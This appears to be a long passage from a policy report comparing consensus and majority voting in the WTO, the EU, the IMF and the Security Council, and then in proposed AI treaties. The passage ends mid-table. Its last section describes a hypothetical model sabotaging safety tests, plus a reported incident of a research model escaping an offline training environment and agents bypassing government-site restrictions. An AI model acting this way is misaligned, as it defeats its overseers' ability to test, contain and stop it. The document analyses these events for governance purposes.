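| Pauwelyn | Any member that cannot easily escape the rules | Any member that wants to stop a new rule |

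Developing countries were among the firmest defenders of consensus in the WTO, even though they made up about three-quarters of its members in 2005 and so, on Lockwood Payton's ranking, should have preferred voting. Pauwelyn notes that the Singapore and Doha ministerial declarations required "explicit consensus" before members could negotiate on new subjects, so silence would not count as agreement.

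This is easier to reconcile with Pauwelyn's theory than with hers. But her theory can still apply if developing countries no longer expect to vote together. India's opposition to an investment agreement that many other developing countries supported suggests they might not. A country that is usually in the majority may still want a veto for when it is in the minority on an issue.

Recent events fit Pauwelyn's argument less well. Exit has become easier since the Appellate Body stopped functioning, so members should care less about their veto, yet they still defended consensus in the 2026 reform talks. Pauwelyn attributes this to distrust and years of obstruction, which he says have made vetoes easy to cast, and he expects that abolishing consensus would drive members away. Members may also be keeping the veto in case strong enforcement returns.

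### What deadlock does to Steinberg's theory

Steinberg's theory has a different problem. WTO members began the Doha Round in 2001, but it never produced the broad agreement that American and European officials had wanted. If the largest markets can usually get their way under consensus, they should have been able to conclude the round.

Steinberg offered three explanations in 2009. The first is that developing countries also had to open their markets after the Uruguay Round, so they began to make more demands in return. Rich countries found those demands hard to meet, especially on agriculture.

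Second, developing countries had learned to hold their alliances together by linking issues. In the Uruguay Round they had often cooperated on one issue at a time, so a rich country could offer one of them a better deal and break up the group. In the Doha Round they took common positions on many issues at once. A country that accepted a separate offer would lose its partners' support on everything else it cared about. Package deals can therefore help states block an agreement as well as reach one.

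Third, the United States and the European Community had given up their best threat, which was to leave the WTO as they had planned to leave the GATT. By 2009 the Community had separate trade agreements covering about 40 countries, and the United States had them with 15. These agreements contained their own guarantees of market access, which the partners could still rely on if the two powers left.

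Steinberg denied that a shift in market power had caused the deadlock, because China's and India's markets were still comparatively small. This weakens the claim that market size alone determines who wins. A state with a large market has power over a decision only if it can credibly threaten to close that market to those who refuse. With this amendment, the theory can explain both the success of 1991 and the later deadlock, but Steinberg made this change after the deadlock had begun, so the deadlock is not an independent test of the theory.

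It also leaves out some of the later blockages. The United States did not need an alliance to keep up its objection over the appeal judges, and neither did India over the investment agreement. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* points out that members differ in their ability to keep up a veto, and both countries are large enough to resist pressure that a small state might not.

### Why the theories are hard to tell apart

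If the nine states in the earlier example adopted a 25 per cent cut by consensus, the minutes would not show why the most reluctant state accepted it. That state may have feared a vote. It may have received aid worth 15 points, or a large trading partner may have threatened its exports. Or it may have exaggerated its objections and never minded a 25 per cent cut.

Lockwood Payton calls such linkages "inherently unobservable" when members do not vote. Governments seldom admit that they traded their agreement for something else, and without a roll call nobody can compare what they wanted with what they accepted. She suggests that consensus despite deep divisions between blocs is a credible sign of vote trading. But it could equally mean that the weaker bloc expected to lose a vote, or that its delegates preferred not to make a defeat public.

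The studies she cites on aid and loans examine the General Assembly and the Security Council, where votes are public, so researchers can check whether a country that received more money also voted more often with the donor. At the WTO, they have to rely instead on drafts, interviews and the occasional plan that negotiators describe openly, such as the power play. Threats and payments that worked quietly are the least likely to leave such evidence.

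## Does majority voting make international decisions faster?

The package deals and side payments that win over reluctant states take time to arrange. A body that can outvote the last few objectors needs fewer of these deals, so majority voting should be faster than consensus. Most researchers who have tested this idea, in the laboratory and on thousands of EU laws, find that majority rules save time on ordinary business. Emergencies are harder to study because they are rare and differ so much from one another.

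### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the classic theory in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule for a group without knowing what the group will later have to decide. Miller and Vanberg explain in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* that this person has to weigh two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm that other members' decisions do to the person. They are highest if any one member can decide for everybody, and they fall to zero under unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort members spend reaching agreement. They rise with the number of votes needed and are highest under unanimity, because each member can then hold out for a better deal. The best rule has the lowest total cost, and it may require fewer votes than unanimity.

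In principle, a unanimity rule need not block a project that helps most members a great deal and hurts a few slightly, because the winners can compensate the losers. But both sides must first agree on the compensation, and that bargaining takes time.

Unanimity could cause delay in two ways. First, unanimous acceptance is less likely than acceptance by a majority. If each of ten states has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a text, whatever the others do, the chance that all ten accept is only 35 per cent, while the chance that at least seven accept is 99 per cent. Second, states with a veto may refuse offers that they would otherwise take, though a state might instead be more willing to accept a text if its refusal alone would block the deal.

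### Dividing £20 under two rules

Miller and Vanberg tested the theory on 48 students at Oxford, who had to divide £20 in groups of three. Each student proposed a split, all three voted on every proposal, and a computer picked one proposal at random to count. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10 per cent and the group tried again. Half the students played under majority rule, which required two votes, and half under unanimity. They played 15 times for money, with new partners each time.

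Under majority rule, 87 per cent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 per cent under unanimity. Students offered about 30 per cent of the money, roughly what they could expect from playing another round, also refused less often under majority rule (48 per cent of the time) than under unanimity (64 per cent). They accepted most larger offers under both rules. Miller and Vanberg suggest that students refused less often under majority rule because the next proposal might leave them with nothing.

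In the last ten games, more than three-quarters of the proposals under majority rule gave one student nothing, while under unanimity almost every proposal gave each student at least 30 per cent. A failed first round cost the group £2, so the average loss from first-round failures was about 60 pence under unanimity and 26 pence under majority rule, far less than a student lost when the other two left them out. A person who disliked risk might sensibly have chosen unanimity, even though it was slower.

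The students could not talk to one another, whereas real negotiations consist mostly of talk. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* describes an experiment in which participants could talk, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end without a deal. Groups still talked for longer under unanimity than under majority rule. Buchanan and Tullock also expected unanimity to add more delay in larger groups. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that larger groups were slower under both rules, but that the gap between the rules did not widen.

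Majority rule can also make a group decide too early. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites a theoretical result by Eraslan and Merlo about a group dividing a sum of money that may grow if they wait. A majority may divide the money at once, even when the group as a whole would gain from waiting, because its members cannot be sure they will be in the majority later. Governments in an emergency could make a similar mistake if they vote before they know what is happening.

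### Majority voting and the speed of EU laws

The EU provides the best data outside laboratory experiments. Its treaties have long required unanimity on some subjects and allowed a qualified majority on others. Its records show when the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed each law and when the Council adopted it.

Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, studied 5,183 proposals for binding legislation from 1984 to 1994. The median time from proposal to decision was 156 days. After allowing for the subject, the type of law, the year and the European Parliament's role, they estimated that proposals needing unanimity took more than 4.8 times as long as those under majority rule. No other factor they measured had as large an effect. Their method, event history analysis, also includes proposals still waiting for a decision,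 which an average of adopted laws would leave out.

Majority rule may not speed up the hardest cases. In a simpler comparison that did not control for other differences, Schulz and König found that proposals under majority rule were much more likely to pass during the first 300 days. After that, the rule made almost no difference. A proposal that has been stuck for a year may lack even a qualified majority, or ministers may be unwilling to outvote the states that oppose it.

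The estimate of 4.8 may also be too high because governments tended to keep unanimity for matters on which they feared being outvoted, and those would probably have taken longer under any rule. Schulz and König controlled for broad policy areas, such as agriculture and trade, but two proposals in the same area can still differ greatly in how controversial they are.

*In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub, 1999) reached a more sceptical conclusion by looking only at directives, which are laws that set a goal and let each country decide how to meet it. It covered 1,262 proposals from 1974 to 1995. In the first years of that period, proposals under majority rule took 74 per cent less time than those under unanimity. After 1979 the difference shrank to 13 per cent, although the treaty's voting rules had not changed. Golub attributes this to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister that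 year and threatened to obstruct decisions in a dispute over the budget.

Other changes in speed also had little to do with voting rules. The median time to pass a directive fell from 1,177 days for those proposed in 1974 to 236 days for those proposed in 1978, without any reform. The Single European Act, a 1987 treaty reform, extended majority voting, which by the following year applied to more than 80 per cent of newly proposed directives. But these did not pass any faster overall. Although majority voting removed one source of delay, the same reform added another by giving the Parliament a second reading of many laws, which by Golub's estimate made them take 147 per cent longer.

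Later work has not settled how large the effect is. König, who co-wrote the rival study, recounts in König (2008) that Golub re-analysed a larger sample of 1,669 directives and found that the effects of three variables had changed direction. Golub (2007) then concluded that majority voting had sped up the most important kinds of legislation throughout the EU's history. König also notes that another analysis by Golub and Steunenberg contradicted some of the earlier findings on majority voting after 1987.

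Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022), in *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union*, examined 1,124 directives that the EU adopted between 1990 and 2019 and found that the voting rule had no effect on speed after 2004. However, their sample contains only adopted directives. If unanimity blocked some proposals, leaving them out makes unanimity look faster than it was.

Researchers also disagree about whether more members mean slower decisions. *Too big to run?* (Hertz and Leuffen, 2011) argues that each enlargement of the EU makes agreement harder to organise and so slows law-making. Golub (2007) found that enlargement had sped up decisions, while Kaveshnikov and Domanov found that only the 1995 enlargement had slowed them. Even the accession of ten countries in 2004 had no significant effect in their data.

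The studies of EU voting rules compare decisions by whether the treaty allowed a majority vote, not by whether ministers outvoted anyone. They are therefore good evidence about how the possibility of a vote affects speed, but weaker evidence about the effect of voting itself. Golub infers from the rapid decisions of the 1970s that ministers were using majority votes widely, but the possibility of a vote could have had the same effect.

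### Output across 30 organisations

The EU has courts, a powerful executive and decades of shared habits, so its experience may not apply elsewhere. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, studied 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011, half of them global and half regional. They counted the decisions that each organisation's main body adopted every year. They compared each count with the organisation's own past rather than with other organisations, because some adopt a dozen decisions a year and others several hundred.

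Organisations whose formal rules gave more room to majority voting increased their output more in the long run. The researchers scored the rules on a scale where zero means that every state has a veto. A move from 0.12 to 0.37, roughly from the lower quarter of their data to the upper quarter, was associated with a rise of 0.14 in an index that compares a year's output with the average of all earlier years. On a second index, which compares a year's output with only the previous three years, majority rules had no clear effect on their own. Further moves towards majority voting raised output in the short run only in organisations that already relied on it heavily. In organisations that had mostly used consensus, such reforms were associated with lower output at first.

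This is evidence about productivity more than speed, because a body that adopts many decisions may still take years over each one. Sommerer and colleagues also measured formal rules, which they acknowledge states sometimes ignore. Still, the effect appeared slowly. If a new majority rule works partly by changing what delegates expect of one another, an organisation that adopts one during an emergency may see little benefit in time.

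### Why some crisis decisions are quick

In her book *Time to React* (2014), the political scientist Heidi Hardt looked beyond formal rules to explain why some regional organisations respond to armed conflicts faster than others. She collected data on response times, interviewed 50 ambassadors to the African Union, the EU, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and concluded that informal ties explain much of the difference. Ambassadors who know and trust one another can find out privately what a colleague needs and deal with objections before a meeting starts.

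This is plausible, and it helps explain how a body that needs everyone's agreement can still act fast. But members of all four organisations normally seek consensus on peace missions, even though the African Union's Peace and Security Council may decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. Hardt's cases therefore cannot show how much time the members would have saved by outvoting one another. Ambassadors may also overrate the importance of personal relationships, since building them is a large part of their job.

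Urgency also speeds up decisions. *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026) analysed 2,139 EU proposals from 1999 to 2024 that needed the approval of both the Council and the Parliament. In two of its models, a proposal that responded to a crisis was about 1.7 or 1.8 times as likely to pass in any given month as a comparable proposal that did not. The Council decides nearly all such laws by qualified majority, so the voting rule can hardly explain the difference.

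Even so, these laws were slow for an emergency. During the eurozone debt crisis, the EU took 405 days to pass one package of financial rules and 545 days to pass another, compared with an average of 639 days for all laws in the study. Majority voting did not remove the need to draft the laws and negotiate with the Parliament. The EU can go faster under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council adopt certain economic emergency measures without the Parliament's approval. Bressanelli and colleagues report that the Council did this 14 times between 2019 and 2024.

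### Five emergency decisions

A decision has to pass, take legal effect and change what states do. A voting rule directly affects only the first step. The table shows the three steps separately for five decisions. The starting point differs between cases because some crises begin with a sudden event and others build up over months.

| Decision | Vote | Time to adopt | Time to take effect | What happened next |
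|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF loan to South Korea, 1997 | Approval by the Executive Board | 13 days after Korea announced its request | First $5.6 billion available at once | The Fund paid from money it already had |
| Security Council Resolution 1373, 2001 | 15 to 0 | 17 days after the attacks of 11 September | Binding at once, but many states had to pass new laws | Every UN member sent in a report, many of them late, and enforcement was uneven |
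| EU relocation of 120,000 asylum seekers, 2015 | Four states against, one abstention | 13 days after the proposal | 3 days | Together with an earlier scheme for 40,000, it moved about 34,700 people |
| IMF emergency loan to Ukraine, 2022 | Approval by the Executive Board | 13 days after Russia's full-scale invasion | Within days | The Fund paid from money it already had |
| EU freeze on Russian state assets, 2025 | Two states against | 9 days after the proposal | Almost at once | The assets stayed where they were |

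### Fast agreement in the Security Council and the IMF

Resolution 1373 ordered every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Few international decisions have placed such broad duties on so many states so quickly. But the Security Council did not need its power to decide by majority vote, because all 15 members voted yes, including the five that could have vetoed the resolution.

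The Security Council was much slower in 2020, under the same voting rule. On 23 March the UN Secretary-General called for a worldwide ceasefire during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Council did not endorse the call until 1 July, 100 days later, because the United States and China disagreed about whether the text should mention the World Health Organization. That resolution also passed unanimously. The difference in speed came from how much the permanent members agreed, although a body without vetoes might have settled the wording sooner by voting on it.

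The IMF's power to decide by majority vote probably mattered for its loan to Ukraine. Loans need only a simple majority, so the director who represents Russia could not have blocked it alone, whereas a single formal objection can block a decision at the WTO.

But preparation also explains much of the Fund's speed. Its members have already paid in the money, so no parliament has to vote before the Fund can lend it. Mexico devalued its currency on 20 December 1994, and the Board approved a large loan 43 days later. The Fund then created an emergency procedure with faster staff work and shorter notice for the Board. It used this procedure for South Korea in 1997, under the same voting rule. The time to approval is not fully comparable, since it is counted from the devaluation for Mexico and from the request for help for South Korea, but the new procedure was designed to save time in the steps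 before a vote.

### Relocating refugees: a quick vote and slow results

In 2015 the EU adopted two similar plans for relocating asylum seekers, one by consensus and one by majority vote. On 27 May the Commission proposed moving 40,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Governments insisted on dividing the places by consensus, and the Council adopted the plan on 14 September, after 110 days. On 9 September the Commission proposed moving another 120,000 people. Ministers adopted that plan on 22 September, after 13 days, with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voting against and Finland abstaining.

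The majority vote clearly avoided a deadlock, since four governments were openly opposed. But it did not necessarily save 97 days, because far more people were arriving by September, which put governments under greater pressure to act, and officials could reuse much of the earlier plan.

Carrying out the two plans took much longer. By mid-March 2016 governments had moved fewer than 1,000 people. They eventually moved about 34,700, less than a quarter of the 160,000 places originally announced. Governments divided only about 98,000 of those places among themselves, partly because they later set aside 54,000 for other uses. They filled just over a third of the 98,000.

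The outvoted states account for only a small part of the shortfall. Hungary took nobody, the Czech Republic took 12 people and Slovakia took 16, but Romania took more than 700. Even if these four had filled all of their roughly 9,000 places, more than 50,000 would still have been empty. France had voted for the plan but took only about a quarter of its share, and Spain took about a seventh. Poland had also voted for it, but a new government came to power that autumn and took nobody. Many asylum seekers also did not qualify, because the plans covered only nationalities whose claims usually succeeded.

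The EU's Court of Justice did not solve the problem in time. In September 2017 it rejected challenges from Hungary and Slovakia and confirmed that the majority decision was lawful, but the plan expired that month. In April 2020 it ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken their obligations, but by then they could no longer take part in the plan. A court's power to enforce a majority decision helps much less in an emergency if its judgment comes years later.

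### Freezing Russian assets

EU governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in February 2022, but they had to renew the sanctions unanimously every six months. Twice a year, Hungary could therefore threaten to veto the renewal and release about €210 billion. On 12 December 2025 the Council used Article 122 to keep the assets frozen without those renewals. Hungary and Slovakia voted against, and Hungary called the procedure unlawful.

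This decision was easier to carry out than the relocation plan because it required no action from Hungary and Slovakia, which opposed it. Most of the money was in Belgium, at the financial company Euroclear, and Belgium had voted for the freeze.

A week later, EU leaders considered lending the value of the assets to Ukraine. The Commission had designed the loan so that a qualified majority could approve it. But Belgium feared that it would have to repay Russia if the plan went wrong, and it wanted guarantees that the other governments would not give. The leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead of outvoting Belgium, and they exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost. They had outvoted two states the week before, but they did not need those states' help, whereas Belgium held most of the assets and would have carried much of the risk.

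### How far the comparison reaches

Five decisions are too few to measure the effect of a voting rule, and they differ in subject, urgency and membership. All five passed, so they don't show how often majority bodies fail to act in a crisis. A majority clearly outvoted a minority in only two of them, both in the EU, which is an unusual organisation. We also can't know whether the four opponents in September 2015 would have given way after a month, or at all, if the decision had required unanimity.

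The cases show that a majority can adopt a binding decision over open opposition in less than two weeks. The bodies that did so were already meeting regularly, had staff who could draft a text at short notice, and worked under rules without long waiting periods. Where any of these is missing, voting by majority saves much less time. For example, adjustments to the ozone treaty require six months' notice and new shipping rules take at least 16 months, however quickly the members vote.

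## What voting rules do AI bodies and proposed AI treaties have?

As of early December 2026, no international body created to deal with AI can bind states by majority vote, though some older bodies with wider tasks can. In the EU, the Council and the Parliament can pass laws on AI without every government's consent, and the AI Act of 2024 applies in all 27 member states. The UN Security Council could order every UN member to restrict AI if it found a threat to international peace and no permanent member vetoed the order. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four Security Council meetings on AI between July 2023 and April 2025, none of which included a vote.

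Specialised agencies could also make rules on AI in their own fields. ICAO's Council, for example, could adopt a standard on AI in air traffic control by a two-thirds vote, although any member could then notify ICAO that its own rules differ from the standard.

The broadest agreement on AI is a recommendation on ethics that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), it is the only international document on AI based on a consensus of all recognised countries, but it is not legally binding.

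### The General Assembly's vote on AI experts

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It did so without a vote. But the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 members, whom the Secretary-General had recommended. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

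The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but thought that the expert Russia had nominated might have a conflict of interest. Among the other supporters, Mexico regretted having to vote at all, as did Uruguay on behalf of the Group of 77 and China.

Outvoting the United States worked here because the decision didn't require the country to do anything. The experts' three-year terms began the same day, but the panel only assesses research and reports on it once a year, and no government has to act on its findings.

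### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for a review conference, where many hoped to begin negotiating a binding treaty.

Support looked strong beforehand. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold also cites a UN vote on 29 October, in which 163 countries backed a resolution, as evidence of wide support for controls on AI weapons. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding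 instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiations. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up 77 per cent of its members, which would have been enough in a body that could decide by a two-thirds majority.

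Because the parties could not vote, the supporters had to keep weakening their text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes through the last night:

| Time | What the proposed text would have had the parties do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
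| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. Delegates said in the hallways that its chief negotiator claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for weapons treaties, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told him about closed meetings. But JURIST also reports that a group of experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant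 step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

The most reluctant states had no vote to fear, so they lost nothing by waiting, and each concession brought the text closer to what they already accepted. The phrase "by consensus" in the final text also gives them a veto over the experts' work.

A majority vote would have started negotiations in Geneva, but it would not have restricted Russian or American weapons, because a protocol to the convention binds only the states that accept it. The supporters could still get a treaty with the same limit outside the CCW, by taking it to the General Assembly and adopting its text by vote, as the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013.

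### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the only binding international treaty on AI, but it can bind its parties only after it enters into force. That requires five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *What Does AI Success Look Like?* reports that in March 2026 the convention had signatures from 18 countries and the EU but did not yet bind anyone.

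The convention gives no body the power to impose new duties by majority vote. The parties are to meet in a conference that adopts its rules of procedure by consensus and can recommend how to interpret and apply the text. An amendment takes effect only if the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approves it and every party then accepts it.

The convention's existing duties would also do little to control the most advanced systems. Each party carries out the convention's principles through its own law and may choose how to deal with private companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that signing the convention gives states no obligation aimed specifically at general-purpose models.

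### Intelsat, a satellite body with weighted votes

Some researchers have designed AI bodies that would have much stronger powers. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, proposes modelling one on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in the 1960s that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it shared control with its allies to win a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union.

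Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the voting rules that Intelsat's founders agreed in August 1964. Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so it could block any decision. But to pass fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed allies holding another 12.5 per cent.

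Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent of the vote, so the United States also needed some European votes. But if members had not agreed within 60 days on budgets, contracts, launches or the satellites themselves, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. The United States could then win with those three allies alone, so European governments could delay such a decision for two months but not stop it.

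Most of Intelsat's decisions were unanimous. As at the IMF, everyone could calculate who would win a vote, and members usually agreed.

The founders needed only two years to set up Intelsat, partly because the United States kept the first negotiations small and promised to renegotiate the terms later. The renegotiation began in February 1969, and the new agreement, which capped the American share at 40 per cent, did not take effect until four years later.

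Forethought acknowledges that AI differs from satellites in ways that could help or hurt such a project. The United States now depends more on its allies, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands. This gives allies a reason to demand better terms, which could slow the talks. AI's military uses are also more important, so the United States may be less willing to share it.

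### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a draft treaty for an organisation that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The note says that it is a work in progress and that many of its details are probably wrong, but it is specific enough to show how the votes would work.

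The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow shares of equity:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them.
- Countries "in good standing", which agree not to train the most advanced models themselves, would share 10 per cent.
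- Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies that bought equity would get no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds. These include releasing a model, setting limits on the values that developers give it, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. The United States could block any of these, but could not pass one alone. If all equity carried votes, it would need another 14.7 per cent of the vote, which is nearly everything the other founders hold.

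That safeguard could fail because the last 23 per cent of the equity would go on sale in stages, and some of it would go to companies. If only equity with votes counts towards the total, and other states have not yet bought any of that 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to pass a major decision alone. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits that condition.

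Members would also agree not to use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model unless the organisation approved and supervised the work. The organisation could change this limit, and the draft does not list that as a major decision. So the United States could apparently decide by itself how much training other members may do, without ratification or a waiting period.

Countries that lost good standing would be shut out of all trade related to AI. This would put pressure on most states, but a two-thirds vote to enforce the rules against the United States could not succeed without American support. The proposal therefore relies on physical controls. Leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted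 model, and unlocking the model would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until they know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Its limit for banned runs is one thousand times lower than Forethought's.

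The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body could change the limits quickly, but its changes would last only if the Council approved them, and any Council member could veto them.

Although the Council would decide by consensus between Washington and Beijing, other countries could join the treaty without a seat and would have to follow the limits those two had set. In effect, the two members would have the power of a majority over all the other parties. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve a change. They also expect the Council to admit other states with power over AI development. Each new seat would make the Council more representative, but it would also add a veto and so make decisions harder to reach.

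The table compares the two proposals with the original Intelsat.

| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat for AGI | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Members, by use of the system | States, by equity | United States and China at first |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority of votes | Majority of votes | Consensus |
| Major decisions | US votes plus 12.5 per cent, later 8.5 per cent for some | Two-thirds of votes, perhaps also two-thirds of founders | Consensus |
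| Who can block alone | United States | United States | Each Council member |
| Do decisions bind at once? | Yes, for running the system | Apparently | The technical body's can start quickly but need Council approval to last |
| Remedy against a state that refuses | Little needed, since members owned the system jointly | Exclusion from AI trade, shutdown switches | Sanctions, visa bans, chip export controls, and disruption of dangerous projects |

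Neither proposal would let the other members outvote the United States, and MIRI's would protect China in the same way. The states that lead in AI could impose limits on everyone else, but new limits would bind them only with their consent. They might not join otherwise. MIRI's penalties would also be hardest to use against the two countries best able to build superintelligence, since each could veto action against itself. The draft's support for each country's own efforts to check on the other is meant to compensate for this. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

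### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal is much less specific about how decisions would be made. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

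The announcement does not mention a voting rule, a threshold or a veto. It also does not say whether the compact would bind governments, who could change it, or what would happen to a country that broke it. The choice of the G20 suggests a political commitment, because the group has no founding treaty and its leaders adopt declarations by consensus. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, but only for discussion.

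## Would a majority power speed up AI decisions in a crisis?

No international body has yet voted to stop the training of an AI model, so consider an imagined case. An American company finds that the most advanced model it is training has been sabotaging safety tests, which is strong evidence that the model is dangerous. The company stops the run, but two rivals, one American and one Chinese, are using similar methods and will reach the same point in about six weeks. The United States, China and 58 other states belong to a treaty whose members can order every developer to stop this kind of training. Would the rivals stop sooner if two-thirds of the members could adopt that order over the objections of the rest?

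### Seven stages between a warning and a halt

1. Detection: the company notices that something is wrong.
2. Shared evidence: other governments receive enough information to judge the danger themselves.
3. Convening: delegates meet, with instructions from their capitals.
4. Agreement: the members adopt the halt.
5. Legal effect: the halt becomes binding.
6. National orders: governments tell the developers in their territory to stop.
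7. Compliance: the developers stop, and somebody checks that they have.

Majority voting directly shortens only the time members take to agree. The treaty's notice period determines how soon they can meet, its waiting period determines when a decision binds them, and each country's law determines how quickly its government can give an order. One can infer that a majority power might even slow the sharing of evidence, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to hold back information that would help the other side.

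An incident in 2026 gives some idea of how long the other stages take. On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI got out of a training environment that was supposed to be offline and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and somebody ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

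Extending the halt to other models took longer. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company announced the wider pause hours after disclosing other incidents on Friday 25 September. The decision may therefore have taken up to five days, even though a single company controlled all the runs and had no foreign government to persuade.

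Evidence can take much longer to reach outsiders. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with health statistics in June, but that the authorities did not hear of it until September. OpenAI itself may not have noticed for some of that time.

The last step can be very quick. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But that figure is for an order from the company's own staff, so it doesn't include the time a government would need to issue an order and confirm that the company had obeyed.

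### The timeline in days

The table applies four procedures to the imagined case:

- The ozone-style procedure copies the Montreal Protocol's notice and waiting periods.
- The two standing councils have delegates permanently on call, and their decisions bind at once. One decides by consensus and the other by a two-thirds vote.
- Under the pre-agreed halt, developers must stop as soon as a technical body confirms certain warning signs. The halt then stays in force unless a majority of members lifts it.

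The two 183-day periods come from the Montreal Protocol, and the five days of bargaining come from its 2007 meeting. The other numbers are assumptions, as is the idea that each stage begins only when the previous one ends.

| Stage | Ozone-style | Council, consensus | Council, two-thirds vote | Pre-agreed halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared evidence | 14 | 14 | 14 | 2 |
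| Convening | 183 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
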